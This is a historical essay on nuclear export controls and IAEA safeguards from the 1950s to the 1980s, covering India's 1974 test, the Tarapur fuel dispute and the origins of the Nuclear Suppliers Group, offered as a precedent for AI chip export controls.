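# Nuclear Supplier Controls of the 1970s and 1980s as a Precedent for AI Chip Export Controls

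## What nuclear suppliers sold, and what IAEA safeguards checked

Nuclear supplier controls are the conditions that governments attach to exports of reactors, nuclear fuel, and related equipment and know-how. They took shape mainly in the 1970s and 1980s, when a handful of industrial countries, the supplier states, sold most of the nuclear technology on the world market. Many more countries wanted this technology for electricity and research. Because a civil nuclear programme can bring a country part of the way to a bomb, suppliers asked recipients for a promise of peaceful use. They also made inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body that began work in 1957, a condition of sale. Under this inspection system, called safeguards, the IAEA uses accounting, seals, cameras and visits to check that nuclear material does not go into weapons.

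The history of nuclear supplier controls bears on whether sellers of a technology with both civil and military uses can keep selling it and still prevent the military use. The United States has faced a version of this question since 2022, when it began to restrict exports of artificial intelligence (AI) chips. These chips, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, are processors built for the parallel arithmetic of training and running AI models. A customs officer can stop a shipment of chips much as he could stop a reactor part. Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, are closer to blueprints, because anyone who holds them can copy them as a file.

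From the Second World War until the mid-1950s, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain treated sharing nuclear information, material or equipment as a crime. According to an IAEA booklet on the aims and limits of safeguards (1983), they gave this up because three states had built weapons anyway by the early 1950s, and a fourth, France, seemed likely to follow. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed exports under safeguards instead. A year later, at a United Nations conference, these three countries and France declassified most nuclear technology but kept uranium enrichment techniques secret. Still, by 1983 ten or more countries had enrichment technology, most of them through methods other than the one the first nuclear powers had used. The IAEA thought embargoes had slowed proliferation but would become less and less effective, and might push some states into building their own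 uninspected plants.

### Two routes to weapons material

A nuclear weapon needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Both come out of plants that also have civil uses.

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to a few per cent, while weapon designers want 90% or more. Officials classify uranium enriched above 20% as highly enriched.

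The enrichment methods relevant here all use uranium in the form of a gas and exploit the tiny difference in weight between the two kinds of uranium atom. In gaseous diffusion, compressors push the gas through porous barriers that the lighter molecules cross slightly more often. The plants are huge and use a great deal of electricity. A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning cylinder that throws the heavier molecules outward. A centrifuge plant needs far less power and space, so it is easier to hide. In nozzle enrichment, which also uses a lot of electricity, a jet of gas runs round a tight curve and an edge separates the heavier outer stream from the lighter inner one. Each pass enriches the uranium only slightly, so operators link many stages in a row. A plant's civil purpose gives its supplier little assurance, because further passes through the same kind of equipment can take uranium from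 reactor grade to weapons grade.

Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and it leaves the reactor in the used fuel, mixed with leftover uranium and intensely radioactive waste. To extract it, a country needs a reprocessing plant, where operators behind heavy shielding dissolve the fuel and separate the plutonium chemically.

A power reactor alone therefore gives its owner no usable weapons material. The fresh fuel is not enriched enough for a weapon, and the plutonium in the used fuel has to be separated from the waste by reprocessing. So suppliers came to treat enrichment and reprocessing as sensitive technology. They came to treat heavy water production the same way, because heavy water lets a reactor run on natural uranium and so make plutonium without an enrichment plant.

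A buyer could still give a credible civilian reason for wanting a reprocessing plant. According to the IAEA, planners had expected since the 1950s that breeder reactors, which run on plutonium, would replace the existing types, and breeders would have needed large-scale reprocessing. A secret interagency report, the National Security Council Under Secretaries' Committee's *Action Plan for Implementing NSDM 235* (1974), judged that plutonium was the weapons material many countries would soon have in quantity. It also judged that the spread of enrichment plants could before long matter more than any decision about American sales of enriched uranium.

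### How safeguards work

Nuclear material suits inspection unusually well because, unlike explosives, poison gas or bacteria, it is easy to detect and measure accurately. It also helped that in the early years the material was scarce, expensive and present in only a few countries. In the 1950s, suppliers began to write inspection into their sales agreements instead of relying, as before, on the good faith of the parties. Officials of the exporting state did the checking at first. The IAEA gradually took over and made its first inspection in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway.

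The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), a model agreement known by its document number, INFCIRC/153, sets out the procedure most fully. Within about a month of the agreement's entry into force, the state sends the IAEA an initial report declaring all the nuclear material that the agreement covers. It also gives the agency design information for each plant: the layout, the route that material takes through it, and the operator's accounting methods. The agency uses this information to divide the plant into "material balance areas", zones small enough for someone to measure everything that enters and leaves.

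Bookkeeping follows. The operator records every receipt and shipment, the state reports the changes monthly, and at intervals the staff stop and measure what is actually there. The difference between the books and the measurement is the "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − measured closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 310 kg. Its books then show 90 kg. If the staff measure only 88 kg, 2 kg are unaccounted for. The difference may be due to theft or just measurement error, and much of the work of safeguards is determining which.

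Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between measurements. Once they have measured a container and sealed it, they don't need to measure it again while the seal is intact. In the early 1980s, the IAEA used pairs of tamper-proof film cameras to photograph reactors' used-fuel ponds at short intervals, and inspectors reviewed the film every two or three months.

Inspectors then visit to compare the state's reports with the operator's records, count fuel assemblies, and take their own samples and measurements. For routine inspections, they give at least 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and at least a week elsewhere, though the agency may make some visits unannounced. They may go only to "strategic points" that the state and the agency have agreed on in advance. The state can object to individual inspectors and send its own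 people to accompany those it accepts.

INFCIRC/153 also caps this inspection effort. The cap averages 50 inspector-days a year for each reactor. For a plant that handles plutonium, it is 30 × √E inspector-days a year, where E is the number of kilograms of plutonium in stock or passing through in a year, whichever is greater. The cap for such a plant is never below 450 days, so that small plants still get substantial inspection. A plant with 1,600 kg has four times as much plutonium as one with 400 kg, but its cap is only twice as high, at 1,200 inspector-days rather than 600.

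The last step is reporting to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which is made up of member states. Every year the agency's staff tell the Board what they checked and what they concluded. The Director General must also inform the Board promptly if he finds signs of a diversion, or finds that the staff cannot verify that there has been none. A state that keeps inspectors from doing their job can therefore be reported without proof that it diverted anything. The Board can call on the state to correct the problem, report it to the UN Security Council and General Assembly, cut off the agency's assistance, ask for the return of supplied material, and suspend the state's rights of membership.

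The IAEA based its conclusions for 1982 on almost 1,700 inspections at about 500 facilities. In twenty years the Director General had never reported a diversion, but he had twice told the Board that staff temporarily could not give the required assurance. The IAEA wrote that both cases were later resolved. This record covers only the material that states had placed under inspection. The IAEA published the booklet describing it to answer critics, two years after Israel bombed an inspected research centre in Iraq, so the booklet's admissions of weakness probably deserve more weight than its account of success.

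### How much material, and how soon

An inspector cannot look for every missing gram, and INFCIRC/153 sets a more modest objective: the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities". A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material from which a state could make one nuclear explosive device, with an allowance for what it would lose in manufacture. It is larger than the minimum mass for a chain reaction. Timeliness depends on the "conversion time", the time that a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a weapon. The values that the IAEA used in 1983 were these:

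| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium as metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium as metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (about 10 tonnes of natural uranium) | about 1 year |

The agency based its conversion times on a state that has prepared thoroughly. According to its later glossary, as quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, this means that the secret facilities already exist, the staff have tested the processes, and the non-nuclear parts of the device are ready. A less prepared state would take longer, but a government that meant to cheat would have good reason to complete these steps beforehand.

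The targets are achievable at a reactor. Fuel comes in large, numbered assemblies, and inspectors aim to detect the loss of even one. An assembly from an ordinary power reactor contains at most half a significant quantity of plutonium. Inspectors also check the camera film every two or three months, which fits the conversion time for used fuel.

Reprocessing and enrichment plants were harder to safeguard. Their material was a liquid, a gas or a powder, and measurements of it carried an uncertainty of around 1%. In the plant with 400 kg of plutonium, that came to 4 kg, or half a significant quantity. With 1,600 kg, it came to 16 kg, so enough plutonium for two bombs could go missing within the measurement error. A proper inventory also required shutting the process down and cleaning it out, which often took longer than the seven to ten days within which the agency would ideally detect a loss.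 Operators would accept one or two such stoppages a year. The agency aimed to detect losses of plutonium and highly enriched uranium within two to three weeks, and tried to do so with partial inventories and, at some larger plants, inspectors permanently on site.

In 1983 this was still mostly a problem for the future. Nearly all the large plants with weapons-usable material were in the nuclear-weapon states and outside safeguards. At the smaller plants, with one exception, the agency could detect the loss of one significant quantity, though sometimes with difficulty. At some plants that handled low-enriched uranium, it had settled for a goal of detecting the loss of up to five significant quantities. It argued that whoever took the uranium would still have to enrich it further or irradiate it in a reactor, and might be caught doing so. That argument seems fair where the state has no secret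 plant for either step. The lesson for suppliers was awkward, because inspectors were least able to check the plants that lead most directly to a bomb.

### What inspectors could not do

Inspectors could not search a country for undeclared plants. The state listed what it had, and routine inspectors visited only agreed points at the listed sites. INFCIRC/153 also allows "special inspections", which can extend to other locations, when the agency finds the state's information inadequate. However, the agency must first consult the state and get its agreement to the extra access. If they disagree, the Board can declare the matter urgent and call on the state to act.

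Officials gave this weakness their full attention only in the 1990s. *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), a report from the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, concluded that checks on known sites had dealt with only part of the proliferation problem, and probably not the most important part. In 1997, well after the sales of the 1970s and 1980s, the IAEA's Board approved an additional protocol, a supplementary agreement that gave the agency more legal authority to look into undeclared activities.

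Inspectors also could not stop a diversion under way. They had no guards or power of arrest and could only raise the alarm. The 1974 report by the National Security Council Under Secretaries' Committee called material accounting a "post facto mechanism" and urged guards, barriers and alarms as a supplement. Those measures protect a plant against thieves and terrorists, but not against the government that owns it. The report accepted that safeguards and national intelligence would have to suffice against diversion by a government.

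Safeguards worked by making a government expect that a breach would be detected and punished, but the punishment was doubtful. The IAEA conceded that states are very reluctant to say in advance how they will punish a breach. The League of Nations' measures against Italy and the UN's against Rhodesia had achieved little. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* also warns that even after the IAEA detects a violation, the rest of the world may be unable to compel compliance in time. A supplier that still had fuel or spare parts to withhold was in a better position than the IAEA to punish a breach.

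### Facility safeguards and full-scope safeguards

The scope of IAEA inspections in a country depended on which of two kinds of safeguards agreement it had signed. The older kind follows the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System (1965, as Provisionally Extended in 1966 and 1968)* (1968), or INFCIRC/66. It produces facility safeguards, which cover what a supplier has sent, anything the recipient submits voluntarily, and the nuclear material that comes from either. If a country puts its own uranium into a supplied reactor, safeguards extend to the plutonium that forms there. They don't cover a second reactor built next door without outside help, unless the country submits it.

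INFCIRC/66 had other weaknesses. Safeguards on material could lapse when the underlying agreement expired, and INFCIRC/66 described continuing them for plutonium made in a supplied plant only as "desirable". The recipient's basic promise was not to further any military purpose, which left room to argue that it could build a "peaceful" nuclear explosive, which is how India described the device it tested in May 1974. Later agreements of this type explicitly rule out all nuclear explosives.

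The newer kind of safeguards came with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other country that joins gives up nuclear explosives and accepts full-scope safeguards, which cover all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, whoever supplied it. In return, Article IV promises the parties the fullest possible exchange of peaceful nuclear technology. The safeguards follow INFCIRC/153, which excludes mines and ore and lets a state withdraw material for a non-explosive military use, such as submarine propulsion, after making an arrangement with the agency. A party can also leave the treaty on three months' notice.

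By the end of 1982 the treaty had 118 members without nuclear weapons. Eleven other countries that were not recognised as nuclear-weapon states were running or building nuclear plants without full-scope safeguards. In seven of them, agreements for individual facilities covered every substantial nuclear activity that the IAEA knew of, but nothing obliged those countries to put new plants under inspection. The other four, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, ran both inspected and uninspected plants. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, India, Israel and Pakistan were the three countries where the agency still applied safeguards only to specific items in 2024.

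The difference between the two kinds of agreement is large for a supplier. With facility safeguards, it can learn whether the buyer is using the supplied reactor to make material for bombs, but not whether engineers trained on that reactor are building another one elsewhere, or whether the sale has freed the country's own uranium for a weapons programme.

### Article III.2 and the trigger list

Article III.2 of the NPT also prohibits parties from supplying nuclear material to a country without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards apply. The same rule covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce material usable in weapons. The treaty's drafters did not define that phrase, so it was unclear whether a pump or a steel tank qualified. An exporter who required safeguards on such items would lose business to one who did not.

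Fifteen states that sold nuclear goods, or expected to, met informally in Vienna from 1971 to 1974. Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, chaired the group, which became the Zangger Committee. The committee's *History* says that one aim was to put the treaty's export rule into practice "on a basis of fair commercial competition". In 1972 the members agreed on two memoranda, one for nuclear material and one for equipment. Most of them announced their acceptance in letters that the IAEA published on 3 September 1974 as INFCIRC/209. People called the memoranda the trigger list because exporting a listed item triggers safeguards.

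The Zangger Committee set three conditions on the sale of a listed item. The recipient must not divert the material involved to nuclear explosives, must accept IAEA safeguards on the item and on material made with it, and must not pass the item to another country without nuclear weapons unless that country also accepts safeguards. NTI's *Zangger Committee (ZAC)* notes that these conditions bear on sales to countries outside the NPT, since treaty members already have full-scope safeguards. The committee asked countries outside the treaty only for facility safeguards, so they could buy a listed item from a committee member and keep another plant closed to inspectors.

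The understandings were not legally binding. Each government declared separately that it would apply them through its own export laws, and the committee decided by consensus. The arrangement depended on every seller trusting the others to follow it.

France's absence from the committee was serious because France was a major exporter and had also refused to sign the NPT. In the US papers collected in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), officials feared that other suppliers would ignore the list if they thought France might undercut them by selling the same goods without safeguards. This fear was more about commercial competition than about bombs, since one large seller outside the rules could take the orders and weaken other suppliers' willingness to insist on inspection.

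The trigger list also left out technology, because the committee followed the wording of Article III.2, which covers only material and equipment. A firm could sell drawings, license a process or train a recipient's engineers, and the recipient could then build an enrichment or reprocessing plant with its own steel and labour. If no listed item crossed a border, nothing triggered safeguards, although the knowledge might help a weapons programme more than any single machine. In a report dated 25 March 1974, less than two months before India tested its device, the National Security Council Under Secretaries' Committee recommended talks with the other suppliers about enrichment and reprocessing technology.

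## India: a reactor sold on a promise of peaceful use

India tested a nuclear device on 18 May 1974, under the desert at Pokhran in Rajasthan. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had given India as aid, and the United States had sold India the heavy water to run it. Both suppliers had obtained a promise of peaceful use but had not arranged for IAEA inspection. The Indian government called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and maintained that it had kept its promise.

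### How India obtained the plutonium

Canada offered the reactor under the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth aid scheme for Asia. *CIRUS Reactor* (1956) summarises the agreement of 28 April 1956, which was made before the IAEA existed. Canada paid the external costs of design, manufacture and supervision and trained the staff. India provided the site, local labour and materials, and promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. The fuel could come from either country, on terms that the two governments would settle before the reactor was ready.

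Canada modelled CIRUS on its own 40-megawatt NRX reactor at Chalk River. Martin (1996) writes in *Exporting Disaster*, a report for an anti-nuclear campaign, that Canada had built NRX to make plutonium for American weapons. A heavy-water reactor of this type runs on natural uranium, which India could mine at home. Its operators can also replace the fuel often. Weapon designers prefer plutonium from fuel that has spent only a short time in a reactor, because it contains fewer unwanted isotopes. In 1964 State Department analysts noticed that India was changing the CIRUS fuel as often as every six months. According to IBTimes UK, they concluded that India could start developing weapons if it chose to.

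India still had to separate the plutonium from the used fuel, which it did in its own reprocessing plant at Trombay, near Bombay, commissioned in 1964. The basic chemistry had been public since the declassifications of the mid-1950s. India had not bought the plant under a safeguards agreement, so no supplier had a right to inspect it.

### Where the contracts failed

The United States sold India 21 tons of heavy water for CIRUS, under a contract that American officials later dated variously to 1956 and 1960. A State Department (1970) telegram to the embassy in New Delhi quotes the central clause, which allowed India to use the heavy water only at home and only "in connection with research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes". India also had to keep the heavy water and not resell it.

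The clause restricts the heavy water, which is harmless by itself, but does not mention the plutonium that the reactor would make with it. Washington argued that the promise also covered that plutonium and any more that India made by using it as fuel. This reading is reasonable because the heavy water's only use in CIRUS was to sustain a reaction that produced plutonium, but the text India signed did not state it.

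The contract also left "peaceful purposes" undefined. The term was ambiguous in the late 1950s because the United States itself was studying the use of nuclear explosions to dig harbours and canals, in a programme called Plowshare. *Ploughshares and Swords* (Sarkar, 2022), a history of the Indian programme, has a chapter on 1964 to 1970 titled "The Plowshare Loophole". Indian representatives told American officials that they saw no breach in using nuclear explosives to build canals or reservoirs.

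The United States later tried to close this gap. In a memorandum to India's Atomic Energy Commission on 16 November 1970, it argued that the technology of peaceful explosives was "indistinguishable from that of nuclear weapons", so using CIRUS plutonium in any explosive would violate the heavy-water contract. India replied that it did not intend to develop weapons, but it claimed the freedom to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, as Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* recounts.

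The Americans were right about the physics, because a device that can excavate a harbour can also be used as a weapon. Their legal position was weaker, because one party to a contract cannot settle the meaning of a disputed term by sending the other a memorandum years later. They also kept treating peaceful explosions as a separate category when it suited them. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed weeks after India's test, left such explosions to a separate agreement. The State Department's *Telegram 171545 From the Department of State to All Diplomatic Posts* gave diplomats guidance on the point because some foreign observers took the treaty as an admission that the two kinds of explosion differed. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2006), India now admits that it was testing a weapon design.

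Even a precise definition would have needed someone to check compliance. A legal annex to Sisco's *SRG Meeting on Indian Nuclear Developments* (1972), a State Department briefing, describes CIRUS as subject to a peaceful-use guarantee "but not inspection safeguards". Canadian officials had relied on the figures that India chose to share, and in March 1972 they told American diplomats that India had stopped sharing them about eighteen months earlier. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) calls this a "blackout" of statistics on plutonium production. In 1972 Canada's Atomic Energy Control Board also judged that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass it off as scrap or processing losses.

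The United States could not establish what had happened to the heavy water it had supplied. Three months after the test, the Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* still recommended trying to clarify the "use, or non-use" of the American supply in making the plutonium. Heavy water from different sources is interchangeable, and India also produced some of its own. Without independently verified records, it would have been hard to prove whose heavy water was in the reactor when a given fuel rod was irradiated.

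By the 1960s the suppliers were writing better contracts. The 1972 annex allows a comparison of the terms at three Indian sites:

| Plant | Foreign supply | Promise | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRUS | Canadian reactor, US heavy water | "peaceful purposes" | None |
| Tarapur (1963 agreement) | US reactors and enriched fuel | "solely for peaceful purposes", no "military purpose"; covers plutonium from the plant and later generations of it | US inspection rights, which the IAEA took over in 1971 |
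| Rajasthan 1 (1963 agreement) | Canadian reactor and uranium, US heavy water | peaceful purposes; special rights over plutonium made while the US heavy water was in use | IAEA |

The Tarapur promise still did not include the word "explosive", but inspectors could at least count the fuel at Tarapur and Rajasthan. According to the annex, if India used plutonium from an American-assisted reactor in a bomb, it would probably come from CIRUS, since the others were under inspection. India did use plutonium from CIRUS.

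### Warnings before the test

The suppliers had plenty of warning. Canada discovered in 1968 that India might be developing a nuclear device, according to a later release by the National Security Archive. Canadian Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau told India that it should not use Canadian plutonium for any kind of nuclear explosive. In August 1972, American intelligence judged the odds "roughly even" that India had decided to test a device.

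The suppliers still had little influence over India. A US interagency study of September 1972, published by the National Security Archive, called the American ability to affect events "marginal" and warned that visible pressure could hasten a test. Its legal annex found that withholding enriched uranium from Tarapur was the only nuclear sanction that might hurt. India could eventually lose up to 400 megawatts of electricity, unless France or the Soviet Union supplied the fuel instead. India might also retaliate by refusing to pay the $15 million it owed for fuel and the $73 million it owed on the reactor loan.

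On the day of the test, David Schneider of the State Department reviewed India's earlier statements for the American ambassador. Indian officials had spoken only of studies, not plans. Schneider's cable, *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974), concluded that there was "no dissimulation" in the record. India had not exactly lied about its intentions, and it had told the Americans in advance that it read the contract differently.

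### Canada breaks off, the United States hesitates

Canada suspended its nuclear cooperation with India within days. The suspension affected the second power reactor at Rajasthan, which was still under construction with Canadian equipment. The two governments negotiated for two years over safeguards for India's other plants, but Canada ended the relationship for good in 1976. That December, it began requiring all countries without nuclear weapons to join the NPT or accept full-scope safeguards before it would sign new nuclear agreements with them.

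Washington reacted more mildly. In June 1974 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told the Canadian foreign minister, Mitchell Sharp, that American safeguards had been "lousy" too, according to the National Security Archive. Sharp asked how they could now stop the technology from spreading, and what they should tell Argentina and Egypt, which also wanted nuclear power. Kissinger apparently had no answer. His adviser Winston Lord was more exact at a staff meeting that summer, saying "there were not safeguards in the Indian case," according to the State Department's *Minutes of Secretary of State Kissinger's Analytical Staff Meeting*.

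American officials disagreed about whether to accuse India of a breach. The Atomic Energy Commission argued in a paper that silence would undermine the 1970 memorandum and encourage other countries. But it also advised waiting until India had given new assurances about Tarapur, which continued to receive fuel. The State Department had predicted in 1972 that a weak response would lower other countries' inhibitions, while a harsh one would use up whatever influence the United States had left.

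Canada deliberately mentioned the American heavy water in public. *CIRUS reactor's role in a U.S.-India nuclear agreement*, a later polemic, claims that this disclosure angered Congress and led to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. It was probably one of several causes, since West Germany's and France's agreements to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants also alarmed Congress.

### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978

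The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which President Jimmy Carter signed on 10 March 1978, required most of the conditions that the CIRUS contract had left out. To get an export licence for reactors or fuel, an American seller had to show that IAEA safeguards would cover the item and any material made with it. The recipient had to rule out every nuclear explosive device, including research on one, so it could no longer claim an exception for peaceful uses such as digging canals. It also had to keep the material physically secure, and it needed American consent to reprocess the material or send it to a third country. If the United States transferred sensitive technology, the same conditions applied to any plant built with it.

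These conditions applied at once, but a further one, full-scope safeguards, came with a grace period. The safeguards requirement applied to all licence applications that arrived after 10 September 1979, eighteen months after the Act became law, and to earlier applications if the first shipment would leave after 10 March 1980. Joseph Nye, then a senior State Department official, told Congress soon after the Act passed that a recipient in effect had two years to put all its peaceful nuclear activities under safeguards or lose American supply. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the independent agency that issued the licences, later quoted this testimony against the administration.

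The Act did not exempt existing contracts. A government that had bought an American reactor in the 1960s and kept to its terms could be refused fuel unless it opened to inspection plants that the original agreement had never mentioned. India was the obvious case. The Act also declared the aim of confirming to customers that the United States was a reliable supplier, which was bound to conflict with the new condition wherever a long-term contract was already in place.

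If the Commission refused a licence, the President could still authorise the export by finding that refusal would seriously harm non-proliferation or otherwise jeopardise national security. Congress could then overrule him by passing a resolution against the export in both houses.

### Tarapur

Tarapur, north of Bombay, had two American-built reactors. Unlike CIRUS, they needed enriched uranium, which India could not make in quantity. The United States had promised in the 1963 agreement to supply all of it for twenty-five years.

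The first dispute, over about seven tons of fuel, came only weeks after the Act became law. Carter approved the export, and an attempt in the House of Representatives to block it failed. Two applications for larger shipments followed, in September 1978 and August 1979. Both met the September 1979 deadline, but neither shipment had left by the second deadline in March 1980.

The administration argued that the only test under the law was when the exporter had reasonably planned to make the first shipment, and that nobody had filed early to avoid the deadline. The Commission disagreed, and in May 1980 it voted 5 to 0 that it could not find that the licence criteria had been met. President Carter overrode the Commission in *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (1980), a message to Congress dated 19 June, and authorised the export of 39,718 kg of low-enriched uranium and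 replacement parts.

Carter argued mainly that stopping deliveries could weaken safeguards. India could claim that the United States had broken the agreement and thereby released India from its duty not to reprocess the fuel it already had. That might have put the plutonium in Tarapur's used fuel beyond American control. Carter also hoped to keep talking to India about its uninspected plants, and he wanted good relations with a large democracy in the region after the revolution in Iran and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

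His opponents thought the exception would ruin the rule. Senator John Glenn, one of the Senate's nuclear experts, said after the vote that it would now be "practically impossible" to persuade other countries to accept safeguards, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Uranium sale refuels nuclear debate*. Some other arguments against the sale contained factual errors. The League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Proliferation* (1980), a guide to senators' votes, claims that India would not let other nations inspect Tarapur, although the IAEA had been inspecting it since 1971. The companion page on the House vote, *Sale of Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980), says India used earlier fuel shipments for its bomb, but the plutonium came from CIRUS.

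The foreign affairs committees of both houses voted against the sale, and the full House did the same in September, by 299 to 98 on the League's count. According to a press report in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Carter telephoned several wavering senators from Air Force One. The resolution to block the sale failed in the Senate on 24 September by 46 votes to 48, and Congress would have stopped the shipment if two of the 48 had changed sides.

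India thanked Carter but made no concessions on full-scope safeguards. Fuel supply after 1980 also remained unsettled, because any new application would be subject to the full-scope condition. In July 1982, during Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed that France would take over the supply, and India and France concluded the arrangement that November. France did not then require full-scope safeguards, and the existing inspections at Tarapur continued. In 1972, the American lawyers had named France as one of the two countries that could make a fuel cut-off ineffective.

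Carter was right that supplying fuel could preserve the inspections at Tarapur, though a French supplier kept them going. He had also hoped that fuel would persuade India to grant wider access, but it did not. The sanction was also poorly targeted, because Tarapur was under inspection and had contributed nothing to the 1974 test, while CIRUS, whose fuel India could make itself, ran until 2010.

### What the cut-off cost, and what it taught

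Canada's withdrawal slowed India's power programme. The two reactors at Rajasthan offer a nearly controlled comparison because they share a site and a design. The first, finished before the break, delivered power in late 1972, about seven years after construction began. The second lost its Canadian suppliers partway through construction and took more than twelve years, reaching the grid in late 1980. Indian engineers had to find or make parts they had expected to import, and heavy water was scarce.

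Some of the delay may have had other causes. Sarkar argues that the size and variety of the Indian programme hid its flaws and failures, and an embargo is a convenient explanation for a late reactor. The embargo was also incomplete. After Canada stopped supplying fuel and equipment, the Soviet Union began selling to India, which reduced the penalty. It sold only under safeguards, so India still had to accept inspectors on what it bought. Moscow had tried to talk India out of testing, but it did not criticise the test afterwards.

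Critics of the cut-off say that it drove India to build its own reactors and heavy-water plants, outside any supplier's control. India did build both, and by the mid-1990s the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, a campaign group, counted six Indian copies of the Canadian design in operation and four more under construction, in addition to the inspected reactors at Rajasthan. The group objected that Canadian help at the inspected plants also taught Indian engineers how to run the uninspected ones.

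But India had wanted this independence long before 1974. Sarkar describes a strategy, going back to Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru and the physicist Homi Bhabha, of buying from many countries at once to keep "freedom of action". In 1971, India began its own power station near Madras, based on the Canadian design. It also chose natural-uranium reactors to avoid depending on foreign enriched fuel. The cut-off probably made self-reliance more urgent and harder to argue against at home, and it removed the chance to attach safeguards to later sales. India would probably not have stayed a dependent customer even if Canada had kept selling.

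The effect on other buyers is harder to measure and may have mattered more. A power station runs for decades, so a buyer has to trust that the supplier will still deliver fuel under later governments. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act changed the terms of a contract fifteen years after it was signed. Canada had similarly halted uranium shipments to its own allies in the European Community and Japan in 1977 until they agreed to stricter terms. Of these allies, only Britain and France had ever tested a nuclear device. Governments already considering their own enrichment plants could now present them as insurance against North American politics, whatever their other motives.

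Supplier unreliability is a serious objection to supply controls, but not to every cut-off. If a supplier will never withhold anything, its conditions are only requests, which is roughly all Canada and the United States had at CIRUS. The reliability problem was worst where the supplier changed the conditions after the sale. India could plausibly complain about Tarapur, where it had accepted inspection and the United States then demanded more. It had much less cause to complain about Canada, whose prime minister had warned it against using Canadian plutonium in a nuclear explosive.

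## The London guidelines of 1974–1978: what the suppliers agreed

After India's test, Canada could refuse to sell to India, but it could not stop another country from taking the order. The Zangger Committee's list of exports that required safeguards left out technology, and France did not belong to the committee. Between 1974 and 1978, the main exporting countries negotiated broader rules in London, which became known as the London guidelines. The countries that wrote them became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

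### A small meeting, in secret

Kissinger, who like President Nixon had been dismissive of the NPT, took up the idea of a suppliers' meeting without much enthusiasm. At a staff meeting on 2 August 1974, he said that the United States should not "go charging around the world, like Don Quixote" over problems that ought to worry other countries more. He argued that any new nuclear power would threaten fifty other countries before it threatened the United States. But he agreed to go ahead if other exporters shared the responsibility, and he wanted to approach Moscow and Paris first.

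Later that month, Kissinger's advisers offered him a choice between a "low visibility" meeting of the most advanced nuclear industrial states and a large, well-publicised conference. According to the National Security Archive, he chose the small meeting, probably because he thought it would be easier to manage. The seven countries on the list were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. It included none of the developing countries that were buying the technology.

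The Soviet Union was easy to persuade. It still exported little nuclear technology, but it had co-sponsored the NPT and followed the treaty's norms in its nuclear dealings. Kissinger's advisers worried only that Moscow would dislike being the one Communist government among American allies. They proposed to describe the seven as the "nucleus" of a larger group that could later include Soviet allies. The State Department began making approaches in October, and by late December the Soviet Union, Britain and Canada had agreed to attend.

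The United States sent each government a paper with five points for discussion, which Stewart (2025) lists in *Finally a functional regime*, a history based largely on British files. Suppliers would sell only under peaceful-use agreements and with IAEA safeguards, and would require physical protection of plants and material. They would show "special restraint" in selling weapons-grade material and enrichment or reprocessing technology, and might set stringent conditions on sensitive sales to regions at risk of conflict.

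### What France asked for in return

The United States needed France to take part. West Germany said that it would attend only "if all key suppliers" did. Japan had not replied by December, and the Americans thought it unlikely to join without France. The reason was probably fear of French undercutting, which had already troubled the Zangger Committee. West Germany was also arranging to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, and it could resist strict rules more easily while France was resisting them too.

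France had its own reasons to want controls. Kissinger's advisers believed France did not want more nuclear powers in Western Europe. It had also invested in enrichment plants, which would lose customers if other countries built their own. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing took proliferation more seriously than his predecessors had. But France had refused to sign the NPT and prized its independence. French diplomats feared they would seem to be joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves, or that the other suppliers would isolate them and press them to accept policies they disliked.

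In talks with the Americans, the French accepted the first two points. They opposed both a general commitment to non-proliferation and safeguards on a buyer's entire fuel cycle, according to *Page 16 from FCO 66751* (2023), an archive's summary of a British briefing. But they were interested in safeguards on later plants that a buyer built from supplied technology. They also told the Americans in confidence that France would, on its own, require its customers to put any future reprocessing plant under safeguards, whether or not they had outside help building it. According to *Page 36 from FCO 66751* (2023), the Americans were relieved and decided not to brief other governments, for fear of offending the French.

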